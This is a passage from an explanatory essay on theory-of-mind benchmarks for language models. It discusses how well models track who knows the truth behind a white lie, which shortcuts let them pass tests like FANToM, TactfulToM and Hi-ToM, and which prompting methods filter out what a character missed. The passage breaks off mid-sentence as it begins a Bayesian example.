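The nearest substitute is a 2026 rerun of FANToM, which contains no lies. A post on the online forum LessWrong, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, used 174 of FANToM's question sets and had a small language model mark the answers. GPT-5.5 completed 67.4% of the sets, compared with the students' 87.5%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro each completed more than 60%. The new models were still weaker on questions that asked for a list than on questions with two options.

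Two of the errors in the post would matter when working out who could recognise a lie. Opus 4.8 said that Nathaniel knew about another man's volunteering in Ecuador, which had come up before Nathaniel arrived. GPT-5.5 left Cash off a list because he never explicitly confirmed something he had heard others discuss. In the story of Ana's excuse, the first kind of error would add Ben to the list, and the second would drop Cleo.

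### Scores that depend on the format

Chain-of-thought prompting cut GPT-4o's correct detectability lists from 28 to 6. On the same conversations, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about individual characters from 45% to 54% for lie detectability and from 74% to 82% for info accessibility. It would be odd for a model to get better at judging each character but much worse at judging all of them.

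The prompt is a more likely cause. It contains an instruction to output only the names, separated by commas, followed by an instruction to think step by step. A model that writes out its reasoning breaks the first instruction, and a program that reads the response as a list may find sentences instead of names. Llama 3.3's results fit this explanation. With chain-of-thought prompting, it got none of the 84 detectability lists right and only one of the 140 info accessibility lists, but it still answered 64% of the yes-or-no detectability questions correctly.

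Even without chain-of-thought prompting, the two formats rank the models differently. Llama 3.3 had the best score of all on the yes-or-no detectability questions (69%) but completed only five lists. GPT-4o completed the most lists but scored 45% on the yes-or-no questions, which is below chance. Neither format alone reliably shows which model better understands who could recognise a lie.

Another reason o1's results are hard to interpret is that some of its failures probably have nothing to do with lies. One of the simplest questions in the benchmark is a multiple-choice question about who discussed the real reason for the lie. GPT-4o answered it correctly in 83 of 84 cases, and o1 in only 56. o1's poor performance is also unusual, because de Haan and colleagues found that reasoning models did better than most other models on most of the theory-of-mind benchmarks they compared.

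### Better without the truth

Liu and colleagues also break two models' results down by how much of the truth the conversation contains.

| Level | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3: was the statement true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: a truth that contradicts the lie | 3 of 34 (9%) | 9 of 34 (26%) | 27 of 34 (79%) |
| 2: a truth that does not settle the matter | 2 of 27 (7%) | 5 of 27 (19%) | 14 of 27 (52%) |
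| 3: no truth | 1 of 23 (4%) | 9 of 23 (39%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The detectability lists add up to 6 for GPT-4o and 23 for DeepSeek-V3. These totals match the chain-of-thought runs, not the direct answers, which total 28 and 20, so the conflicting instructions may partly explain GPT-4o's low scores here.

Surprisingly, DeepSeek-V3 did best on conversations where nobody states the truth. Liu and colleagues read its reasoning and found that it mainly checks which characters have access to which information. They suggest that these conversations give it less information to track and so less to confuse.

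The answer key may be a simpler explanation. It is unclear whether the key counts the observer, but this matters only when there is a truth for the observer to know. A model that always named just the liar and the accomplice would be marked right at level 3 either way, but would be marked wrong at level 1 if the key includes observers.

The rise may also be chance. The gap between nine lists out of 23 and nine out of 34 would often arise in samples this small even if the levels were equally hard. The score also dips at level 2, which does not fit a steady benefit from having less truth to track.

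DeepSeek-V3's correct lists at level 3 do not show that it detected the lies. It got nine lists right but correctly answered only eight of the questions about whether the statement was true. In at least one conversation, then, it correctly listed everyone who knew the answer to a question that it got wrong itself.

### Can models track beliefs but not apply them?

Liu and colleagues report that the models track beliefs reasonably well but do much worse at working out who could detect the lie. The researchers offer two explanations. The models may be able to track mental states but not use them to work out what each character can do. Alternatively, their success on belief questions may be superficial, and they may lack the second-order reasoning needed to judge who could detect the lie.

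Part of the gap comes from the format, because the belief questions are multiple choice and a list is harder to guess. It is fairer to compare only the list questions, where GPT-4o drops only from 42% on info accessibility to 33% on detectability, but DeepSeek-V3 drops from 56% to 24% and o1 from 37% to 5%. The models therefore have some extra difficulty with the lie itself, but they also gave many wrong lists on the questions about who knows a piece of information.

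Models do even worse at identifying the liar's motive. When Liu and colleagues asked why the liar had made the statement, DeepSeek-V3 picked the right option 75% of the time, but scored only 26% to 36% when answering in its own words, depending on the marking method. GPT-4o dropped from 54% to between 17% and 27%. A model that can pick "to spare Ben's feelings" from four options may not produce that answer unprompted. Every model got both the truth of the statement and the reason for it right in fewer than half of the conversations.

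TactfulToM scores only the final answers, so these figures don't show which of the two explanations is right. A model that wrongly lists Ben may have lost track of his absence, or it may have noticed the absence but failed to conclude that it should leave him off the list. A test would have to score each step separately to distinguish these errors.

### From what someone heard to what they believe

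Jung, Kim and colleagues built such a test in *Perceptions to Beliefs* (2024) by adding labels to two existing benchmarks. Percept-FANToM labels each utterance in FANToM's short conversations with the characters who heard it. Percept-ToMi does the same for ToMi, whose short stories involve objects that move while somebody is out of the room, as in the story of Sally and Anne.

Eight models were tested on two tasks. In perception inference, the model labels every line with its audience. In perception-to-belief inference, it receives the correct labels along with the text and answers the benchmark's ordinary questions about beliefs. For Ana's excuse, the labels would show that only Ana and Cleo heard the original confession, and the model would have to conclude that Ben still thinks Ana might have to work.

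The models labelled lines well, getting an average of 92.6% right on Percept-FANToM and 78.1% on Percept-ToMi, but the correct labels barely helped them answer the questions. The scores below are for GPT-4o in false-belief cases, where a character has missed something.

| Task | Percept-ToMi | Percept-FANToM |
|---|---|---|
| Labels each line with its audience | 92.5% | 97.7% |
| Answers belief questions with correct labels | 86.3% | 0.6% |
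| Answers belief questions without labels | 90.4% | 1.7% |

The gap between 97.7% and 0.6% is partly due to scoring. The labelling score is the share of single lines labelled correctly, while the FANToM score is the share of whole question sets answered without a mistake. The conversations average about 23 lines, so if errors were independent, a model that labels 97.7% of lines correctly would label a whole conversation correctly about 58% of the time (0.977²³), which is still far above 0.6%. On Percept-ToMi, which is scored by single question, GPT-4o had little trouble with both tasks. Claude 3 Sonnet labelled 88.6% of lines correctly but answered only 38.4% of the belief questions correctly when it had the correct labels.

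Jung and colleagues suggest that the models have weak inhibitory control, the ability to suppress irrelevant information. Even when a model can report that Ben was out of the room, Ana's confession is still in its input and influences its answer.

That cannot be the only problem, because GPT-4o also does badly on FANToM's true-belief cases, in which the returning character hears what they missed and the model has nothing to suppress. It completed only 7.7% of those sets, and 2.0% when it had the correct labels. Some failures on whole sets may instead come from long lists or from the excessive caution that kept Cash off GPT-5.5's list.

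### Knowing what someone believes and acting on it

Other tests examine what a model does with a belief it has already identified. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote two-sentence stories in which a character doesn't know something important. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each of the 1,147 stories comes with three questions:

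- Mental state: is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Behaviour: will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
- Judgement: she paid for the chips. Was that reasonable?

All three have two options, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
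| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Researchers call this the gap between explicit theory of mind (stating what someone knows) and applied theory of mind (using it to predict or judge what they do). GPT-4o scored 15.3% on judgement, far below chance, because it usually called Mary's purchase unreasonable, which would be right if she knew about the mould. This is the omniscient reader's mistake again, even though GPT-4o had answered that Mary didn't know.

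The high scores on mental states should be read with some caution, because the main character is unaware of the key information in every story. A model that always answered "no" would score 100% on the first question without considering Mary. GPT-3.5 scored 36.5%, so not every model has this habit, but we cannot tell from the test how much it helps the others. The gap between the first question and the other two might therefore exist partly because only the first rewards this habit.

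Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, looked at how much of the gap a model can recover. On the SimpleToM questions, Llama-3.1-8B got 99.4% of mental states right but only 28.9% of behaviours. They then gave it a reminder, a method that Gu and colleagues had introduced. It works as follows:

1. The model answers whether Mary is aware of the mould.
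2. The researchers put that question and the model's own answer into the next prompt, after the story.
3. The model answers the question about what Mary will do.

The reminder raised the behaviour score to 63.2%. It contains only the model's own answer, so it added no new facts about the story. When Saxena and colleagues also adjusted a small part of the model's weights, using a solved example from the same type of scenario, the score rose to 69.7%.

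They propose two hypotheses that resemble Liu and colleagues' explanations. The model may be unable to turn a belief into a prediction, or it may have the relevant knowledge but not use it reliably. The reminder's success favours the second hypothesis for behaviour, but other results do not rule out the first. Solved examples in the prompt raised Llama's behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered its judgement score from 26.2% to 14.0%. On DynToM, a benchmark about mental states that change over time, the best of the three models reached only 42.2% even when given a table of the correct mental states.

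The size of the gap also depends on how researchers measure it. Gu and colleagues had tested Llama-3.1-8B on the same benchmark, where it scored 88.1% on mental states, 38.5% on behaviour and 54.6% on judgement. One difference is that Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to the options instead of having it write an answer. They also tested only models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

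Reminders help larger models too. In Gu and colleagues' tests, a reminder raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. With a reminder, GPT-4o reached 82.8% on behaviour and 42.2% on judgement. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step helped less on behaviour (62.8%) and about as much on judgement (39.2%). In one test item, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o's reasoning covered the danger at length but did not address whether the neighbour knew about the snake. The gap between behaviour and judgement persists in recent tests. In *CogRSI*, from November 2026, chain-of-thought prompting gave 78.0% on behaviour and 58.9% on judgement.

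This helps explain why a reminder works where Jung and colleagues' labels did not. The reminder "Mary is not aware of the mould" gives the model the conclusion about Mary. The labels list only who heard each line, so the model still has to find the relevant lines, detect that Ben didn't hear them and infer that he doesn't know.

SimpleToM provides only indirect evidence about lies. Gu and colleagues would call a question about who knows whether Ana's excuse is true explicit, because it is about a mental state. An applied question would be whether Ben will move his dinner to another day or ask Ana why she is avoiding him. A model could put the right names on the detectability list and still predict that Ben will confront her.

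### Showing the model only what one person heard

If a model cannot ignore what a character missed, researchers can remove it. Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, introduced a method called SimToM, based on the idea in psychology that people understand others by imagining themselves in their place. SimToM uses two separate prompts:

1. The model receives the story and a character's name, and lists the events that the character knows about.
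2. The model receives only that list, without the original story, and answers the question.

In one example, a woman fills a cup with whole milk. A man swaps it for oat milk while she isn't looking, and she then adds cinnamon. A model given the full story tends to say oat milk with cinnamon when asked what kind of latte she thinks the customer got. If the swap is removed from the story, whole milk is the only milk left for the model to name.

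Wilf and colleagues tested several versions of the method on two-option false-belief questions. The figures are for GPT-3.5 Turbo. BigToM is a benchmark similar to ToMi, but with more varied stories.

| What the model did | ToMi | BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| Answered from the whole story | 67.3% | 41.0% |
| Answered from the whole story, step by step | 34.0% | 56.3% |
| Filtered and answered in one prompt | 58.8% | 50.8% |
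| Filtered and answered in two prompts (SimToM) | 81.0% | 70.5% |
| Used SimToM, with three examples of filtering | 85.5% | 90.5% |
| Answered from a version that people had filtered | 96.0% | 96.0% |

When the single prompt combined SimToM's two steps but left the full story in view, most of the benefit disappeared. The benefit seems to depend on removing the forbidden information before the model answers. The last row shows that, with good filtering, even a 2023 model could answer nearly all of these questions. Most of SimToM's remaining errors therefore came from the filtering.

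PercepToM, which Jung and colleagues designed for their labelled benchmarks, divides the work differently. The model labels each line with its audience, an ordinary program keeps the lines that the character in question heard, and the model answers from those. For Ben, the process would look like this:

| Event | Audience, according to the model | What the program does for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ana tells Cleo that she is free and wants to spare Ben's feelings | Ana, Cleo | removes it |
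| Ana mentions to Dev and Cleo that she is free | Ana, Cleo, Dev | removes it |
| Ben invites Ana to dinner | Ana, Ben, Cleo | keeps it |
| Ana says that she must work | Ana, Ben, Cleo | keeps it |

When the model is given only the last two lines, it has the same information as Ben, so it can answer as if the question were about its own beliefs.

In FANToM's false-belief cases, PercepToM raised the share of question sets that GPT-4o answered entirely correctly from 1.7% to 56.6%, compared with 24.1% for chain-of-thought prompting. When Jung and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's audience labels with the correct ones, the score rose only to 57.1%. GPT-4o's own labels were therefore good enough, and its main difficulty was using them. This seems to conflict with Yi and colleagues' conclusion that models fail such benchmarks mainly because they track events poorly. However, Yi and colleagues tested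 a different model, and their method used a program to apply the record of who heard what, which may explain part of their gain.

Removing what the character missed helped other models less. Claude 3 Sonnet went from 0% to 6.6% and Llama 3 70B from 0.6% to 14.7%, although both labelled about 98% of lines correctly. Lei and colleagues describe a FANToM case in which their own method, RecToM, worked out the character's perspective correctly but then failed to match the question to the right fact.

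PercepToM's scores are also in some doubt. When *CogRSI* ran the method on FANToM, the official scoring program printed a higher total than the individual answers supported. Its totals for every other method matched the answers.

SimToM and PercepToM can only remove information, but Wilf and colleagues point out that understanding someone may require adding it, such as a guess about what the person was thinking. When they tried SimToM on 30 questions about real-life situations, GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes made a helpful inference about the person but often invented things. Filtering would also give the wrong result for Eve, whose employer told her about the office closure before the conversation began. None of the lines she heard mentions it, so the model would treat her like Ben. *PICTURE* (2026) proposes revealing to the model what a character does not know instead of hiding it.

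### Why one person's shoes were not enough

Liu and colleagues considered methods of this kind for TactfulToM and concluded that most would need substantial redesign. Stories like Sally and Anne's have one hidden fact, which each character either knows or doesn't, but a TactfulToM conversation has three pieces of information to track.

They settled on a simpler method, Shoes-of-Others, from *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025). It makes the model begin its response with "Let's put ourselves in Ben's shoes". They applied it to GPT-4o on the two question types that concern one character's point of view. Belief scores rose from 61.6% to 63.9%, and lie ability scores fell from 60.6% to 59.4%.

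Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that methods built around a single person's perspective need adapting for white lies. They may be right, but the experiment is a weak test of that claim. The full method requires fixing the start of a response, which OpenAI's models do not let users do, according to Shinoda and colleagues. The alternative is to put the sentence in the prompt, but this barely affected GPT-4o mini in Shinoda and colleagues' experiments on a benchmark of conversations (77.7% without it and 77.4% with it). Llama 3 8B, whose responses they could control, improved from 54.9% to 67.5% on the same benchmark. Liu and colleagues probably used the prompt version with GPT-4o, in which case a small effect would be expected.

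The method also doesn't hide any of the conversation from the model, so a model taking Ben's perspective can still read what Ana told Cleo. The same was true of the one-prompt version of SimToM, which lost most of the benefit.

Liu and colleagues did not try filtering on lie detectability. That question is about every character, so the method would have to run once for each. The model would receive only what that person heard and answer whether Ana told Ben the truth, and a program would collect the names of those for whom the answer is a well-founded "no". The model should find the contradiction in Cleo's version, which contains both the confession and the excuse, but not in Ben's, which contains only the excuse.

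Dev's version contains Ana's remark that she is free but not her excuse. The question quotes the excuse, which gives the model the information Dev lacked. The model would therefore answer that the statement is false, and Dev would be added to the list. To count only people who could tell at the time that Ana was lying, the program must first check that the excuse is among the lines each person heard.

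## Could a model name the right people without tracking what they know?

TactfulToM's lie detectability question gives a strong hint by naming the target of the lie. For Ana's excuse, it would begin "Was what Ana told Ben true?", followed by a question about who knows the answer. A model could list everyone in the conversation except Ben without checking what anybody heard. This rule is a shortcut because it relies on a regularity in the test, not on what each person knows. A high score is good evidence that a model tracks what people know only if shortcuts could not have produced it.

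### What guesses and fixed rules score

With four people there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible lists with at least one name, so a model that picks one at random is right 6.7% of the time. On TactfulToM, o1 and Llama 3.3 did no better than this. Random guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right, and gets all four in a conversation right one time in 16. If a score requires both the correct list and all four correct yes-or-no answers, random guessing succeeds 1/15 × 1/16 = 1/240 of the time, or 0.4%.

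A model can do better than chance without reading closely. The liar obviously knows the truth and the target presumably doesn't, so the model only has to decide about the two bystanders, which leaves four possible lists. TactfulToM also uses the same four roles in every conversation. If the right answer is always the liar, the accomplice and the observer, then naming everyone but the target is always correct. The last row below shows how this rule would do on an imaginary test in which each bystander knows the truth in half of the conversations, independently of the other.

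| How the model answers | List right | Yes-or-no answers right | List and all four yes-or-no answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.7% | 50% | 0.4% |
| Everyone | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Everyone but the target, fixed roles | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Everyone but the target, varying roles | 25% | 75% | 25% |

All-or-nothing scoring like FANToM's catches models that contradict themselves, but it misses a model that always leaves out the target, because that model's answers are consistent. Always leaving out the target still scores 75% on yes-or-no accuracy when the roles vary, even though it does no better than chance on the two bystanders, the only people for whom the answer is in doubt. A test should therefore report accuracy on bystanders separately.

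If TactfulToM's answer key depends only on the roles and the difficulty level, the same list of roles is right for every conversation at a given level. Level 1 has 34 of the 84 conversations behind the published scores, so a model that always gave the Level 1 list would be right at least 40% of the time. GPT-4o, the best model, scored 33%, so the models evidently weren't using this rule, or weren't using it successfully. A score of 90% from a later model would be harder to interpret, especially if its developers had trained it on similar conversations.

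### Learning the template

Characters also come and go in predictable ways. In TactfulToM's template, only the liar and the accomplice stay throughout, so a model could find the two people who know everything by looking for the two who never leave. Similar rules work on other benchmarks.

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) audited eight theory-of-mind benchmarks in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*. They showed a language model sample questions with their answers and had it propose rules that might predict the answers. They then turned each rule into a simple program and ran it on other questions from the same benchmark. A rule counted as a shortcut if it beat both random guessing and always giving the most common answer by at least 20 percentage points. They separately checked for statistical links between right answers and superficial features, such as the length of an option. Four benchmarks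 failed: FANToM, ToMi, Hi-ToM and ExploreToM.

Hi-ToM did worst. In its stories, characters move an object between containers and leave one by one, and its hardest questions nest four beliefs, as in "Where does Oliver think Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is?" A program that always answers with where the object was when the first person named in the question left gets 95% of all questions right, and 99% of those with three or four nested beliefs. Zhong and colleagues became suspicious when a model they had trained on Hi-ToM did better on these harder questions (over 95%) than on those with one or two nested beliefs (89.5%). In one case, the model worked out what the last person in the chain believed from what that person had seen, then attributed the same belief to everyone else without giving a reason.

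Not every rule in the audit reveals a flaw. On ToMi, the right answer to a question containing "really" or "now" is always the object's last container. These are control questions about where the object is, like the reality question in the Sally and Anne story, so naming the last container is the proper way to answer them.

### Nearby words and common knowledge

The audit found that answering "yes" to FANToM's yes-or-no questions whenever the person's name appears in the relevant stretch of conversation is right 85% of the time. Always answering "yes" would achieve some of this accuracy. In the conversation about Linda's dog, it would be right for 75% of the characters, because three of the four know the breed. The name rule also partly tracks who was there, since each line of a transcript starts with its speaker's name. But it would wrongly answer "yes" for Kailey if Linda mentioned her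 while Kailey was getting coffee.

One answer can also be correct far more often than another. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that "yes" is the right answer to 22% of ExploreToM's questions and "no" to only 4%. A model that always said "yes" would therefore get about 85% of the yes-or-no questions right.

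Another shortcut is to copy a word from the text. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) measures the effect of this shortcut with questions about colours. When the text mentioned only one colour, a model with 3 billion parameters got 94% right. When it mentioned two, the model got 28%, below the 50% expected from guessing between them, because it tended to give the true colour instead of the one the character believed was true. The experiment also shuffled the clauses so that repeating the last colour would not work.

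A model could use a different shortcut for a lie about Santa Claus, because it has already learned in training that Santa isn't real. The table totals TactfulToM's scores for each class of lie, using answers given without chain-of-thought prompting.

| Class of lie | GPT-4o: was the statement true? | GPT-4o: detectability lists right | Eight models: detectability lists right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving imagination | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 23 of 72 (32%) |
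| Emotional soothing | 6 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 7 of 56 (13%) |
| Social evasion | 15 of 36 | 13 of 36 | 55 of 288 (19%) |
| Building confidence | 7 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 16 of 128 (13%) |
| Hiding a mistake | 9 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 11 of 128 (9%) |

Liu and colleagues conclude that models use common sense as a shortcut in the first two classes. For detectability, the table supports this only for lies that preserve imagination. If the characters are two parents, a child and an aunt, a model can name the three adults without reading the conversation, because adults generally know about Santa and young children don't. With soothing lies, such as a symbolic explanation of a death, GPT-4o usually recognised that the statement was false but did no better at listing who knew. The shortcut requires common knowledge about who knows the fact, as well as about the fact itself.

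There are only nine conversations about preserving imagination, so the pattern is tentative. Using common knowledge is also a good way to answer these questions, but they provide little evidence about whether a model can track who knows about Ana's Saturday.

### Do the benchmarks require reasoning about minds?

Lu and colleagues tested this by training small models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on Hi-ToM and ExploreToM, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning rewarded a model for writing out its reasoning and then giving a correct answer in the required format. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to reproduce the right answers.

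Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning both improved the models' scores. With reinforcement learning, the smallest model's score rose from 23.8% to 85.8% on questions with four nested beliefs, although its training had included at most three. But in models of 3 billion parameters or fewer, responses got shorter as scores rose. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses shrank by 88% while its Hi-ToM score rose from 40.7% to 79.2%. Supervised fine-tuning, which didn't train the models to reason, often matched or beat reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues conclude that models may be able to solve these benchmarks without explicitly simulating anyone's mental state.

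The success with four nested beliefs is less impressive because the audit showed that a rule about when one character leaves gets 99% of those questions right. The short responses are weaker evidence, because a model may track beliefs internally without writing them down. The largest models' written reasoning did contain useful information. When the researchers gave one model's reasoning to GPT-4o mini with the conclusion removed, GPT-4o mini's score rose from 30.5% to 77.3%.

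In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026), Sahin, Webb and Frankland studied Qwen2.5-14B's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They copied a head's output from one version of a story into another and checked whether the model's answer changed. One group of heads responded to whether a character's belief differed from the facts. A largely separate group, in later layers, retrieved the answer.

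The first group was not specific to beliefs. Mostly the same heads responded when a photograph showed an object's old location, and when a copied list in a computer program kept a value that the original had lost. The researchers also extracted a signal from the photograph stories and used it to push the model's answers about beliefs towards the outdated location.

This counts against the idea that the model memorised stories like Sally and Anne's, because code has no characters or marbles. It also shows that a model can pass a false-belief task without using mechanisms specialised for reasoning about minds, although Sahin and colleagues leave open the possibility that this model has some. Their stories were simple, with one character and one change. They also cite earlier work in which GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% on stories designed to be difficult, though adults sometimes fail altered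 versions of these tasks too.

### Changing one thing at a time

A shortcut is easiest to spot when two versions of a question differ in one detail that changes the right answer. A model that ignores the detail gives the same answer to both and gets at most one right. If a model answers a share *a* of the original questions correctly and a share *c* of the altered ones, it must get both questions right in at least *a* + *c* − 1 of the pairs. Scores of 80% on each version therefore guarantee only that it got both right in 60% of the pairs.

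Zhong and colleagues made such changes to two benchmarks, for example by replacing "like" with "dislike". On one of them, OpenToM, the score of a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on the answers fell from 83.1% to 66.0%. The score of a version trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering fell less, from 89.1% to 81.2%. They checked the remaining errors by hand and found that most came from edits that had left the right answer ambiguous.

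Another test is to change something that should not affect the answer. In *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), pairs of models negotiated over five issues, and each model had a private table of how much every issue was worth to it. The researchers then gave the finished transcript to a model acting as an outside reader, with its own table, and asked it to name one negotiator's top priority. The reader was right 66.6% of the time when its table matched that negotiator's, but only 51.6% of the time when its table was the inverse, although the transcript was identical. The reader was partly projecting its own priorities onto the negotiator, much as an omniscient reader projects its own knowledge onto Ben.

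### Who saw the object move

Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, adapted 50 scenarios from Hi-ToM into a test with four versions of each story. A character sees an object at location A, someone then moves it to B or C, and the character either sees the move or misses it.

| Object moves to | Character sees the move | Where the object is | Where the character thinks it is |
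|---|---|---|---|
| B | no | B | A |
| C | no | C | A |
| B | yes | B | B |
| C | yes | C | C |

Each version has one question about the object and one about the character's belief, for 400 questions in all. A model that always gives the object's real location gets half of the belief questions right, as does one that always answers A, but neither gets all four versions of any story right.

The researchers used the test to evaluate PIP-ToM, their method for deciding which events may count as evidence about a person's state of mind. An event must meet three conditions:

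admissible = accessible ∧ suitable source ∧ relevant

PIP-ToM keeps a separate store of accessible events for each person. An event is accessible if the person saw it, heard it or did it. Each event is labelled with its source, which matters because a statement is evidence of what somebody said but does not establish that it is true. The event must also bear on the particular belief, goal or intention in question. Evidence for a possible answer raises its score, evidence against it lowers the score, and missing evidence leaves it unchanged. For example, finding a cabinet empty counts against the object being there, but a cabinet the person never opened counts neither way.

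For Ana's excuse, Ben's store would include "Ana said that she must work", but not "Ana must work". Cleo's store would include both of Ana's statements, so the conflict between them could count as evidence about what Cleo believes. Recording who said something avoids the assumption in FANToM that whatever a speaker says is true.

All the methods in the comparison used GPT-4o. AutoToM, an earlier method, weighs possible mental states by how well they explain a character's actions.

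| Method | Object's location right | Character's belief right | All four beliefs in a story right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 100% | 57% | 6% |
| AutoToM | 99% | 57.5% | 18% |
| PIP-ToM without separate stores | 100% | 61% | 12% |
| PIP-ToM | 100% | 98.5% | 96% |

The separate stores helped most when the character missed the move, raising accuracy on those belief questions from 22% to 99%. Without the stores, all 78 wrong answers gave the object's real location, which is the omniscient reader's mistake. The 22% is for PIP-ToM with the stores removed, not GPT-4o alone. GPT-4o alone got both missed-move versions right in 32% of stories, compared with 12% for the reduced PIP-ToM.

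The test starts from a written list of events, so it does not show whether PIP-ToM can work out from a conversation who was in the room. It also varies only where an object is, not whether a speaker is honest. Another result suggests that access alone would not be enough to recognise a motive. On questions about whether one character meant to help or hinder another, removing the separate stores made almost no difference, but removing the part that matches evidence to the question cut accuracy from 84.3% to 67.7%. Liao and colleagues explain that hearing a statement doesn't reveal why the speaker made it.

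### Eight versions of Ana's excuse

The same approach can be applied to lies. The set below is an illustration, not a published test. The conversation has four parts:

1. Small talk.
2. Ana tells Cleo either that she is free on Saturday or that she has to work.
3. More small talk.
4. Ana tells Ben that she has to work on Saturday, and suggests that he invite Dev.

Ana and Cleo stay throughout, and Ben is there for parts 1 and 4. Dev is always there for exactly two parts, so the model can't work out the answers from how long he is in the room. Ana knows her schedule, and it doesn't change. The model answers two questions: who knows whether Ana has to work on Saturday, and who, apart from Ana, heard what she told Ben and could tell at that moment that she was lying? In the answer key, people who hear an honest statement from Ana count as knowing.

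| | Dev hears the truth (part 2) | Dev hears what Ana tells Ben (part 4) | Her statement to Ben | Who knows whether she must work | Who could tell that she is lying | Shortcut exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | false | Ana, Cleo, Dev | Cleo, Dev | leaving out anyone who was ever away |
| 2 | yes | no | false | Ana, Cleo, Dev | Cleo | naming everyone who knows the truth as able to spot the lie |
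| 3 | no | yes | false | Ana, Cleo | Cleo | naming everyone but the target |
| 4 | no | no | false | Ana, Cleo | Cleo | naming people mentioned near the excuse |
| 5 | yes | yes | true | all four | nobody | assuming that there must be a lie |
| 6 | yes | no | true | all four | nobody | counting only those who heard her tell Ben |
| 7 | no | yes | true | all four | nobody | leaving out anyone who missed the first mention |
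| 8 | no | no | true | Ana, Ben, Cleo | nobody | assuming that the target is the one who doesn't know |

Dev hears exactly the same words in versions 3 and 7, which differ only in what Ana told Cleo while Dev was out. Afterwards, he has a false belief in version 3 but knows the truth in version 7. A model that treats everything a character hears as knowledge will get version 3 wrong.

On the question about lying, "everyone but Ben" is right only in version 1. But "nobody" is right in four of the eight versions, so a model could score 50% by always giving that answer. If the set counted only when all eight answers were right, any fixed answer would score zero. A real test would also need to use many different stories and vary which character is in Cleo's position, or a model could learn that the person who never leaves always knows.

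### Is a reliable shortcut good enough?

Someone who builds an assistant for a workplace channel may not care how it works out what Ben knows, as long as it is right. People use rules of thumb too, such as asking whether Ben was in the room. A model that applies this rule carefully to each person and each statement is doing most of what the task requires, whether or not one calls it theory of mind. Yi and colleagues suggest running a program that tracks events on a benchmark to see how much of it such record-keeping can solve. The questions the program can't solve are better candidates for testing whether a model does more than keep records.

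The argument is weaker for rules that depend on how a test was built. The rule "everyone but the target" works if every bystander knows the truth. In a channel with one liar, one target and eight bystanders who each have a 50% chance of knowing it, the rule would produce the right list once in 256 times.

Evidence on whether trained models rely on such rules is mixed. Lu and colleagues' models also improved on ToMi, which they were not trained on. Supervised fine-tuning raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 54.7% to 80.9%, although simple rules also work on many of ToMi's questions. When Zhong and colleagues trained a model of the same size on ExploreToM alone, its score there rose from 62% to about 95%, but its Hi-ToM score fell from 43.6% to about 35%. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) likewise found no significant improvement on unfamiliar benchmarks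 after reinforcement learning. Training on benchmarks that had passed the audit gave better results. A model that learned to reason on OpenToM improved from 62% to 71% on ExploreToM.

These models were small, and larger ones may learn more general rules. Even so, a high score on one benchmark is poor evidence that a shortcut will work reliably elsewhere. The assistant's builder would learn more from versions in which Dev sometimes hears the truth and sometimes doesn't, because a mistake about someone like Dev would lead the assistant to reveal Ana's plans to the wrong person.

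## What if a listener can only suspect the lie?

In the eight versions of Ana's excuse, each person either heard her tell the truth about Saturday or did not, and the answer key was based on that. FANToM and TactfulToM treat knowledge in the same all-or-nothing way, but many listeners have only partial evidence. Cleo would be in this position if she had only seen the train ticket for Saturday on Ana's desk. Marithza was too, because she knew only Jamey's general opinion of upscale restaurants. A key that allows only "knows" and "does not know" has to group such people either with Ben, who has no evidence, or with someone who heard the truth.

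### How suspicious should each listener be?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, can express the difference between Ben and this less well-informed Cleo. Suppose that Ana knows her own schedule, so that her excuse is either true or a lie. Suppose also that one work excuse in ten is a lie, and that Ben and Cleo both know this. The ticket counts as evidence because people with other plans are more likely to have one. Say that 30% of the liars have left a ticket for that day on their desks, compared with 3% of the people who really have to work, who may have bought theirs before they saw the rota. Out of 1,000 excuses, that gives:

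| | Excuses | With a ticket on the desk |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | 100 | 30 |
| Honest excuses | 900 | 27 |
| All | 1,000 | 57 |

Ben has not seen Ana's desk, so for him the chance of a lie stays at 10%. Cleo has seen it, so only the 57 excuses with a ticket matter to her. Of these, 30 are lies, which makes the chance 53%. The same calculation is shorter in odds:

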